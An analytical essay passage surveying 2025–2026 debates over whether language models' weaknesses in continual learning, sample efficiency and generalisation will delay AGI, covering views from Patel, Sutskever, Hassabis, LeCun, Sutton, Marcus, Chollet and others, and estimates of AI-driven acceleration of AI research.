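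This would explain how agents came to do most of Karpathy's coding without continual learning. It also implies that other jobs could become easier for AI if firms wrote more down, which would weaken Patel's case even if models got no better at learning.

In June 2026, Patel turned to sample efficiency, the difference between people and models that Mowshowitz had stressed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He called this close to a million-fold difference, although the low end of his range makes it about fifty thousand-fold. He did not think larger models would close the gap. The standard formula for a model's error has two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the training data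 grows. Making the model infinitely large would remove only the first term, and Patel calculated that such a model would still need about a tenth of the data to do equally well.

But Patel also accepted that this inefficiency may not matter for common tasks. No person could read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer, but a company can train a model on it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The inefficiency still matters for work that varies too much from day to day to prepare for. He put software engineering in this group, and said he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

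*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay that summer, connected the two problems. A model working for one firm sees relatively little data. It can learn a lot from that data in its context window, but the memory required grows with every token. Updating the weights would store the lessons compactly, but it takes far more examples. The autocomplete model in Cursor, a code editor, does learn during use, but it learns only which suggestions users accept, and it does so from more than 400 million requests a day. No single office produces data on that scale. A model therefore has to be able to learn from few examples before it can keep what it learns about one workplace.

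Patel then sketched what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. A model works alongside someone for a week, who then gives it a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developers' software trains what the model learned that week into the base model, so that everyone's sessions improve it. In June 2025 he had seen no obvious way to do this. A year later he could name candidate methods and did not think network design was the main obstacle.

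Patel had changed his view, but less than the essay's title might suggest. Learning from a weekly thumbs up is still far from picking up his taste from passing remarks, as an editor would, and he had predicted from the start that a flawed early version would come first. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay does not change his 2032 date, but it weakens his argument about spending, because he now credits the practice environments with making agents competent enough to be sent out to gain real experience. If that is right, we would also expect heavy spending on practice shortly before models start learning on the job.

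### Sutskever: models generalise worse than people

In November 2025, Sutskever described poor generalisation, a limited ability to apply what one has learned to new cases, as central to the problem. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged so far behind. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model agrees that the bug exists and fixes it, but introduces a second. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model agrees again and brings back the first, and the two bugs can keep alternating.

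Sutskever offered two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or researchers might unintentionally design practice tasks that resemble the tests on which they want their next model to score well. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like a more extreme version of the first.

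Sutskever thought both explanations reflected a more fundamental problem, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepted that evolution could have given people an advantage in vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them reliably from much less material than models do. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning. In June 2026, Patel made the related point that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a person cannot inherit anything like a trained network.

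If Sutskever is right, better learning would come first and lead to on-the-job learning. Transformer reported that he agreed with Patel about continual learning, and he did call it important. He said that even a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, because everyone lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning it. He imagines a superintelligence like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor.

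Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was "like 5 to 20" years away. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", although the companies using them could still earn enormous revenues. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them in public, so nobody outside his company can judge how promising they are. He also has a stake in the prediction that current methods will run out, because he raised $3 billion for a company looking for a different approach.

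### Hassabis: three gaps

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, Hassabis named three gaps in AI models, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums, Says Demis Hassabis*. Models lack continual learning, and they can plan over short periods but not over years. They are also inconsistent, since a system that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary maths wrong if the wording of the question changes.

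Hassabis called such systems "jagged intelligences". Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, reported his argument that human experts don't usually fail at easier versions of problems in their own field. Hassabis also set a high bar for creativity, since he considered it much harder to come up with the right question than to answer one somebody else has posed. He thought AGI could be five to eight years away.

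Hassabis's list is long because his definition of AGI includes every human cognitive ability. Patel starts from what an employer would pay for, so he can treat one ability as the main bottleneck and leave out creativity.

### Memory, sample efficiency or consistency

Their examples show that these are different faults. Sutskever's model reintroduces the first bug while the whole exchange is still in its context window, so a better long-term memory would not obviously help. It would not help with Hassabis's elementary maths question either, because the answer does not depend on anything the model learned in earlier sessions. Consistency alone would not solve the problem in Patel's video editor example, because a perfectly consistent model could still start each session knowing nothing about his audience.

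Better generalisation might help with all three problems. A model that understood the programmer's first correction would be less likely to undo it, and one that understood arithmetic would not make mistakes because of how a question was worded. A model that could learn from a few remarks would improve more over a day of working with Patel, though it would still need somewhere to keep what it had learned. By mid-2026 Patel had come close to this position, since he treated sample efficiency and continual learning as connected problems. Hassabis listed his gaps separately and did not trace them to a common cause.

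The disagreement matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If models mainly lack memory, letting them keep their experience should help them improve steadily over months in the same job. But if they mainly generalise poorly, stored experience would help only with tasks much like those they had already done.

The three men agree more closely on timing than on what is wrong with current models. Counting from when each man spoke, Hassabis's estimate was 2031 to 2034 and Sutskever's was about 2030 to 2045. Patel's even-odds date of 2032 falls within both ranges. But Hassabis was estimating when AGI would arrive, while the other two were estimating when a system would learn as well as a person, and Patel thought some other ability might still be missing after that. Hassabis later changed his estimate the most, and by October 2026 he had cut it to two to three years.

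## The view that language models are the wrong starting point

Hassabis expects researchers to close the gaps he lists within a few years, and by mid-2026 Patel could name methods that might let today's models learn on the job. Other critics think the deficits come from how LLMs learn, so better LLMs will still have them. These critics would expect the sales assistant to lose its correction overnight, because it learned by copying text and then stopped learning.

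Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Steven Byrnes, Gary Marcus and François Chollet all hold some version of this view, but they blame different parts of the method, so evidence against one person's argument may not weaken the others'.

### LeCun: predicting text is not predicting the world

LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks that process images. In November 2025 he left Meta, partly because it had decided to focus only on LLMs, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. At Davos two months later, as Fortune (2026) reported, he said LLMs had been so successful "because language is easy". He said they could pass the bar exam and write code but could not deal with the physical world, and that this was why there were no domestic robots or level-five self-driving cars, which can drive anywhere without human help.

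LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model. In an April lecture, he defined this as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A system with a world model can plan by imagining several actions, predicting the result of each and choosing the best. For example, a robot that needs the bottom plate in a stack could predict that pulling it out would cause a crash, and lift the other plates off first. LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, so he doesn't think that turning an LLM into an agent solves the problem.

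AMI Labs is trying to build world models, which LeCun wants to train on noisy data such as video, audio and scientific measurements. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes the aim as giving machines the physical intuition that people take for granted. The company had raised more than $1 billion by April, but Fortune (2025) noted during the fundraising that it had no proven commercial traction, so the sum reflects investors' confidence in LeCun more than it reflects results. LeCun also now has a financial interest in LLMs being a dead end.

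Coding agents suggest one answer to LeCun's argument. An agent doesn't have to foresee what its program will do if it can run the program, read the error message and try again. The agent that built Karpathy's video dashboard worked this way for half an hour. Trial and error is a good substitute for foresight when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, which is often the case in coding but rarely in driving. His argument is therefore stronger for robots than for office work, although some office mistakes, such as emailing the wrong client, can't be undone either.

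The lack of level-five self-driving cars is also weaker evidence than it seems, because companies train self-driving systems largely on video and other sensor data. Training on text therefore can't explain why those systems fall short. LeCun could reply that they lack a proper world model too, but that would be a fault of current AI methods in general, not of LLMs in particular. The comparison with people still stands, since a teenager can learn to drive with some tens of hours of practice and no AI system can, whether its developers trained it on text or on video.

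LeCun repeated his case at the RAISE Summit that summer, where he called LLMs "completely useless" for signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In the Brown lecture, he forecast that within five years people might at best be convinced that AI is on a good path to human intelligence, but that AI won't have reached it yet. Hassabis's October 2026 estimate of two to three years directly contradicts this, and one of them will be wrong by about the end of the decade.

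### Sutton: imitation without a goal

Sutton won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. He explained his objection to LLMs in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, and the two disagreed almost from the first answer.

Sutton favors AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A chess program has a goal, so it can play a move it predicts will win and correct itself based on the result. A network that copies human text learns only what somebody wrote in a given situation. It has no goal, so there is "no right thing to say" and nothing to check its guesses against. Sutton concludes that pretraining doesn't give a model even rough initial knowledge for experience to improve, because without a goal there is no right answer for that knowledge to approximate.

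Patel objected that a network would have to build a model of the world to predict trillions of tokens of text, which would also answer LeCun. Sutton replied that LLMs can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. When Patel said that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond, Sutton accepted that the model would answer, but said it would not be surprised if the user did something else, since "they will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". The manager's correction, for example, contradicted what the sales assistant had written but left the weights unchanged. Patel was also right that models detect mistakes and change course within a session. This is a kind of surprise, though it doesn't last.

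Patel then asked about models that had learned to solve olympiad problems through reinforcement learning, since they seemed to have the goal of getting the right answer. Sutton said that "the math problems are different". He likened working out the consequences of assumptions to ordinary planning, in which a model can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas a learner has to discover the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting. He therefore partly exempts reasoning models from his criticism, at least when they do mathematics. The exemption also seems to cover coding agents whose programs have to pass tests, which by 2026 were the agents that people found most useful.

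Patel asked why developers could not begin with an LLM and add learning from experience. Sutton admitted that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been. He was drawing on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that can use increasing computation eventually beat methods that rely on what people know. He guessed that researchers get psychologically locked into the approach that uses human knowledge. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program that improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by learning purely from experience.

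Sutton's claim that LLMs are the wrong starting point therefore rests on the history of AI, which is less one-sided than he suggests. AlphaZero could play an unlimited number of games, each with fixed rules and a clear winner. Karpathy's early web agent had none of these advantages and learned almost nothing from experience alone, which is why developers now start from an LLM. Cursor's autocomplete, which learns from whether users accept its suggestions, shows that some learning from experience can build on a language model.

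Sutton's alternative is an agent that would learn throughout its life from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, with no separate training phase. It has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a sense of its current situation, and a model of what each action will lead to. The value function lets the agent learn to pursue goals that are years away. A founder who hopes to sell a company in ten years can't wait that long to learn what works, but signing a big customer raises the estimated chance of success, and that increase reinforces the actions that led to it. Sutton thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system in advance what it needs to know about a particular workplace, and Patel agrees.

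Patel and Sutton disagreed about how much people learn by imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but said imitation was a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. If he is right, the abilities that LLMs have are the easy part of intelligence. But some of the work employers pay for, such as preparing tax returns, requires abilities that squirrels lack.

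Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, but he gave no date, so his prediction is hard to check. He also said that the success of neural networks at language had surprised him, because language had "seemed different".

### Byrnes: new ideas have to reach the weights

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model cannot acquire real continual learning by imitating people who have it. He uses the term to mean lasting changes to the weights that let a learner build one new idea on top of another, which excludes notes in the context window.

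Byrnes asks us to imagine an LLM whose developers have removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the LLM will fail. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which in turn makes no sense without matrices. A student who spends months on the books changes her brain as she goes, so by the sixth week she can read a page that was gibberish in the first. The LLM reads every page with the same weights. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, and Byrnes thinks it would have to work through the whole sequence of concepts within those layers. He doesn't think its own notes would help, because the network would process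 them the same way it processes the textbooks.

People who have debated this with Byrnes reply that the notes help a model more than he thinks. Every token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a conclusion from the last layer can be the starting point for the next pass. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it can absorb quickly, and then to build on them. Byrnes answers that a good textbook already consists of such explanations. Nobody had run the experiment when he made the prediction, but a laboratory could, at least with a small model.

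Byrnes's argument applies to reasoning models and agents as much as to chatbots, since their weights are also fixed while people use them. It applies less to Patel's scheme, in which developers train a week's lessons into the model after a thumbs up. If that worked, Byrnes would credit the software that gathers the lessons and runs the training, not anything the model had learned by imitation. He also believes that further training of this kind won't amount to real continual learning, but the linear algebra example doesn't show that.

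It is also unclear how much work requires building up many layers of new concepts. An accountant who joins a firm mostly learns new facts and habits that fit ideas she already has. One of Byrnes's critics suggested that even AI research may have plenty of easy discoveries left that don't need such deep new ideas. Byrnes has pointed out that although LLMs have produced impressive results, mathematicians do not credit them with useful new concepts. Mathematicians can now test that judgement on the 722 AI-written manuscripts that Karpathy mentioned in October 2026.

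### Marcus: failures outside the training data

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticised neural networks since before LLMs existed. In an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society, which appeared online in March 2026 and was quoted by R&D World, he said he had written in 1998 that such systems often have problems when "you take these systems out of the kinds of things they've been trained on". His examples included models that could not label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and produced wiring diagrams that might kill someone who followed them.

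He argued against waiting for larger models because scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve with more data and computation, are not laws of nature. He compared them to Moore's Law, the long trend toward more powerful chips, which in his view ran out. He had heard for 25 years that a little more data would fix the problem next year.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, partly agrees with Marcus. In the same article he calls the technology "very jagged" and says it struggles with some very basic tasks. But he thinks the models are improving where they are weak as well as where they are strong. One of his engineers could not get a model to do low-level systems engineering, but a later version took a design document, wrote the program, measured its speed and improved it until it was what he wanted. Brockman put OpenAI at 70% to 80% of the way to AGI and expected to reach it within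 a couple of years. One engineer's success with one project is weak evidence for that estimate, and Brockman has a company to promote. The example is still relevant to Marcus's argument, because a failure that disappears in a later version was not a fixed limit of the method.

In 2022 Marcus argued that scaling would not solve the core problems of LLMs, and he later predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. Many users did find it so, but his prediction was little guide to the months after its release. Marcus gave his talk in October, and by December agents were writing most of Karpathy's code. The 2022 prediction is harder to judge. Models still make strange mistakes, as he said they would, but developers have also added reinforcement learning and tools, so progress since then doesn't show what scaling alone would have done.

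Marcus describes the LLM approach as a bet that attention, large amounts of data and sequence prediction are enough for a mind. He would prefer a hybrid system whose parts work in different ways, as he thinks the mind's do. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, a specialised program that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, and he doubts that AGI is even the right goal for now. His criticism is harder to apply to coding agents, because their networks still predict tokens but the agents also run ordinary programs that calculate exactly. If Marcus counts these agents as hybrids, their success partly supports his view, but it also means the industry is less stuck than he suggests.

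### Chollet: learning a skill quickly

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how many it has. By this standard, the one of Sutskever's two programming students who needed much less practice is far more intelligent, even if both do equally well in a contest. He argues in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* that the race to build larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) writes that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

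His puzzles are meant to test this. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to be harder for AI than the original but about as easy for people.

AI systems have since solved most of it. In a talk summarized by machine on Summify, Chollet apparently attributed this to agents that developers had improved through reinforcement learning loops. Such loops could raise scores by giving models extensive practice at similar puzzles. He similarly argued that coding agents do well because tests show immediately whether a program works and because models can learn how programs run, not necessarily because they have become better at reasoning about unfamiliar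 things.

Chollet thinks pretraining has stalled, but he accepts that the reasoning models and agents developers build on it have gained real skills. His explanation fits the facts, though it makes his position hard to test with any single benchmark, since a system may pass simply because it has practised. People who took low scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that LLM-based systems could never solve such puzzles were wrong. Chollet's own claim is about efficiency, and testing it would require counting the practice puzzles and computation a system needs before it can do a new kind of task. His next test, ARC-AGI-3, is meant to do some of this by measuring how efficiently a system explores unfamiliar interactive environments.

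An employer may not care about the distinction, because a model that needs a million attempts to learn a task may still be cheaper than a person if the company can generate practice for the task and check the results automatically. Chollet's measure matters most for the work that Patel worries about, such as the biologist's slides, because each laboratory is different and nobody will pay for a million attempts.

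Chollet's alternative is program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. According to Summify, he expects AGI by 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7, and thinks the code for AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines. He expects AGI sooner than Karpathy, who forecasts a decade, even though he is more critical of LLMs.

Chollet's forecast for AGI also seems to have moved earlier. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his old remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Subtracting that from 2030 would put AGI between 2020 and 2025 had OpenAI taken another path, which is hard to believe. He more likely made the remark when he expected AGI later than he does now.

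### What AI researchers said in 2025

Other researchers share these five men's doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of the field in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The report's panel of 24 experienced researchers gave reasons much like those in this debate. According to The Decoder, they said that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack people's memory for particular events.

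The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research, so the people building the largest models were probably a small minority. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% figure may well reflect the views of far fewer than 475 people, and of people particularly interested in AGI.

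Some answers on reasoning support Marcus's view. Of those who answered these questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. But some respondents might answer differently today, because the association finished the survey by March 2025, before agents took over most of Karpathy's coding and probably before AI systems had made much progress on ARC-AGI-2.

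The AGI question also leaves out a lot that a forecaster would want to know. It covers all current approaches, not only LLMs, and doesn't specify whether a new way of training an LLM would count as scaling or as something new. It also doesn't cover when AGI will arrive or whether LLMs will be part of it, so Chollet could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030.

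## The view that the deficits will yield to current methods

Forecasters with short timelines rarely deny that models forget, make strange mistakes and need far more examples than a person does, but they doubt that these faults will delay AGI for long. Their reasons differ. Dario Amodei expects companies to gradually reduce the faults with existing methods. Others think a model could do a great deal of useful work, or take over most of AI research, despite them. The blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs may be a dead end, but still thinks AGI could come by the early 2030s.

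### Scale, longer context and more practice

In August 2025, two months after Patel's essay, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people from more useful work. He wrote that if companies just kept scaling, they would get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Transformer quotes both men.

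Larger context windows are one way this could happen. The sales assistant's harness could load a whole year of reports, emails and corrections instead of a note or two, and the model could pick up the firm's habits from them. The idea sounds feasible because Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads by adulthood works out to roughly 11 million tokens a year, or eleven times the context window of Claude Fable 5.2.

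A commenter under Patel's essay, who had worked on the problem for almost three years, agreed that this was the right approach but thought it would take a long time. Each token takes more computation to produce as the context grows. A more serious problem is that the first few examples in a window help a model a lot while later ones add little, so a year of corrections might teach it hardly more than a week would. The alternative is to keep training the weights, but it isn't clear that scale helps with that. According to Transformer, some evidence suggests that larger LLMs forget more when they learn new material.

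Practice has a better record. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave Alex Kantrowitz an example in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI's models had long done well in programming contests, but they had never been trained on the messy code that real companies have. From about the middle of 2025, a team at OpenAI collected training data and built practice environments that included some of this mess, such as mid-task interruptions. Brockman said that by December new models were doing about 80% of a programmer's tasks, up from about 20%. His test prompt asks for a website he once spent months building. During 2025 a model needed about four hours and many prompts to get it right, but in December it needed only one prompt.

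These are an executive's impressions of his own product, but they fit Karpathy's account of the same month. Brockman also gave a reason to expect further improvement. He said that a model that knows more after pretraining makes fewer mistakes when it practises, so it learns faster from reinforcement learning. If he is right, models struggled with unfamiliar code partly because they lacked the right practice, and developers reduced the problem without inventing a new kind of learning.

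However, practice works best where somebody can check the result, as Brockman acknowledged. OpenAI began with mathematics and programming because a computer can mark the answers, and he said a poem was much harder to grade. He expects AI graders to help by marking work against written criteria. That might work for a financial model, but it would be harder for Patel's podcast clips, since he has never managed to write his criteria down.

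Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Whether he was right depends on what counts as satisfying. If a model's weights must keep what it learns at work, the evidence from late 2026 is against him. Anthropic's own November flagship still had a June knowledge cutoff, and the model that edited its own weights in that month's preprint did not keep its edits between sessions. Patel's standard, an editor that improves over six months, is even harder to meet. Douglas has a better case if it is enough that users stop minding the lack of continual learning. Few programmers complained about it in their coding agents, as Amodei had told Patel, and saved notes can cover many simple corrections.

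Douglas made another forecast for 2026 that would be easier to judge. According to Patel's essay, he and his colleague Trenton Bricken expected an agent to be able to do a person's taxes from start to finish by the end of the year. Patel himself gave even odds of this by 2028. Fable 5.2's high score on computer use suggests that models now have many of the skills needed, but the test consists of separate tasks, so it doesn't show that an agent can complete a whole tax return.

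### Tasks that fail for other reasons

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that difficulty learning on the job was often not what held models back. He thought Patel had generalised from unusual tasks. In June 2025, agents could not match a software engineer who had three hours to work on a problem, and Greenblatt said this was usually because the models were bad at working as agents or got confused. But his median date for dramatic change was, like Patel's, around 2032, and he also doubted that companies could automate most white-collar work without further progress.

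A person can learn little about a job in three hours. If a competent engineer could do the task on her first morning at a company, a model that fails at it must lack something other than months of experience there.

Greenblatt also thought that Patel, in his hundred hours, had tested the products on sale more than the methods behind them. For the podcast tasks, he guessed that some extra training on Patel's examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably be enough. No company offered this as an easy feature, he thought, because companies still had cheaper ways to improve their models.

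Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree, not of kind. He supported this with a rough calculation. A human brain might perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while companies would soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as a person, with about that much computation, would far surpass any human almost at once. Greenblatt expected developers to reach very capable systems less efficiently, with much more data and computation than a person needs.

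Mowshowitz thought several of Patel's complaints had ordinary fixes. If Claude Code undoes an improvement because its summary leaves out the reason, the programmer can write the reason in a code comment, where the agent will see it. If a model needs four paragraphs of an essay to learn Patel's style, Patel can start each session by giving it a collection of his past edits. Mowshowitz also compared adapting models with training people. An American doctor spends four years at college, four at medical school and several more as a resident before working independently. Few firms have put comparable effort into adapting a model to one job, and he argued that more would do so if models stopped improving.

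With these fixes, the user still has to notice which lessons are worth saving, which a good human editor does unprompted. Greenblatt's point also dates from mid-2025. As agents get confused less often, a growing share of the remaining failures should come from the model not knowing something about a particular workplace. Patel's experience fits both views. His ratings of the models rose without any learning on the job, as Greenblatt would expect, but he still paid people to do the work.

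### Brockman's jagged AGI

If models can do most office work without learning as people do, some definitions of AGI become easier to meet. Brockman gave his estimate of 70% to 80% when Kantrowitz asked whether he agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AGI had already arrived. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and said it was "still going to be jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer.

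Brockman's forecast therefore doesn't require every deficit to disappear. A system that forgets each conversation could meet his definition of AGI if saved notes were good enough for nearly all desk work, but it would not meet Hassabis's definition, which includes every human cognitive ability. Even if the two men forecast AGI for the same year, they could be predicting quite different systems.

Brockman's percentage is a personal judgment rather than a measurement. He said that he was using his own definition and that deciding where to draw the line was, for the moment, more a matter of "vibe" than of science. Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of when the work will be finished, because the last part of a project can take longer than the rest, as in Karpathy's "march of nines" at Tesla.

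Brockman also had to defend OpenAI's recent decision to shut down its video generator and concentrate on its GPT models. He told Kantrowitz that the company had "definitively answered" whether text models could lead to AGI. Amodei and Douglas have similar interests, since Anthropic also needs investors to believe in rapid progress. In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy suggested that people who oversold agents might be trying to raise money. The same suspicion applies to LeCun and Sutskever, who have their own companies to fund.

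Staff at these companies see models before anyone else, so their optimism may reflect knowledge as well as self-interest. Outsiders can't easily separate the two. A forecast with a date, such as Douglas's, is more useful than a general claim that general intelligence is close, because outsiders can check the forecast.

### Automating AI research first

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also replied to Patel's essay. He agreed with most of it but put even odds on AI learning on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to write code better than the best human programmers by early 2028. That would start the speedup in AI research that his scenario describes, so an innovation that feels like it belongs in 2032 could arrive later in 2028.

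On this argument, AI can transform research before it overcomes its deficits, provided it is good enough at research to help remove them. Greenblatt thought that AI would probably automate AI research completely before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

Models have become more useful to researchers. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to investigate, but a researcher has to be able to do both.

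In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

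Anthropic based this figure on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators see much of what its employees can see, so they may be able to check future figures.

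The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. A task counts only once it moves from close direction to light supervision, so a modest improvement can add a lot of work to the total. The person supervising can also still supply the memory and judgement that Claude lacks. Anthropic's figure weakens Patel's objection that a system without a child's ability to learn is unlikely to solve the problem of learning, because such a system now leads a good deal of research work. But people still decide the purpose of most of that work.

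The speed of research matters more for a forecast than the share of the work that AI does. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By then Claude was writing a large majority of the company's code. One reason for the difference is that people could not review the code as fast as Claude produced it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

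AI could nevertheless speed up research a lot before it can work alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review covered claims about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but the point applies to later ones too.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

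Kokotajlo's forecast needs more than a faster year or two. He expects each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether this is happening. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep speeding up its own progress even after companies stopped adding researchers and chips. In their model, that depends on the product of three quantities:

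- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows;
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort;
- how much better algorithms raise a model's capability.

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up as AI improves. If it is below 1, AI still helps, but the acceleration fades unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year while, they assume, research effort triples. They put the effect of better algorithms at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself only if the product of these two numbers and the productivity gain from each extra index point exceeds 1, so each point has to make AI research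 more than about 15% more productive. From what engineers report about their own productivity, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, although they think the 9% is rising.

The paper describes this as a rough calculation, and the result is quite sensitive to the inputs. Its table includes another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But the paper may also underestimate the growth in research effort, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that growth would raise the threshold. The 9% is also uncertain,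 because it depends on engineers' self-reports, and METR has found that people answer such questions poorly.

Progress can still be fast if the result is below the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a separate mathematical analysis, points out that AI can improve rapidly without any self-amplification, for example because of larger investments. The loop can also strengthen for some time before anyone sees an acceleration.

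For these deficits, it may matter more which kind of research speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at making training cheaper without improving much at accounting. They expect AI to help most where it can check ideas quickly, such as by testing in minutes whether a piece of code runs faster. But these gains are limited, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed.

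Continual learning may be at the slow end. To find out whether a new method lets a model improve over six months in an office, researchers may have to watch it for six months, or find a shorter test that predicts the result. They also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million automated researchers would still have to share those chips. Kokotajlo could answer that they would choose their experiments better, and that a crude solution would be enough at first. In *AI 2027*, the developers train the model on recent experience every week and later every day, which is close to what Patel himself sketched a year after their exchange.

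### A new paradigm may not take long

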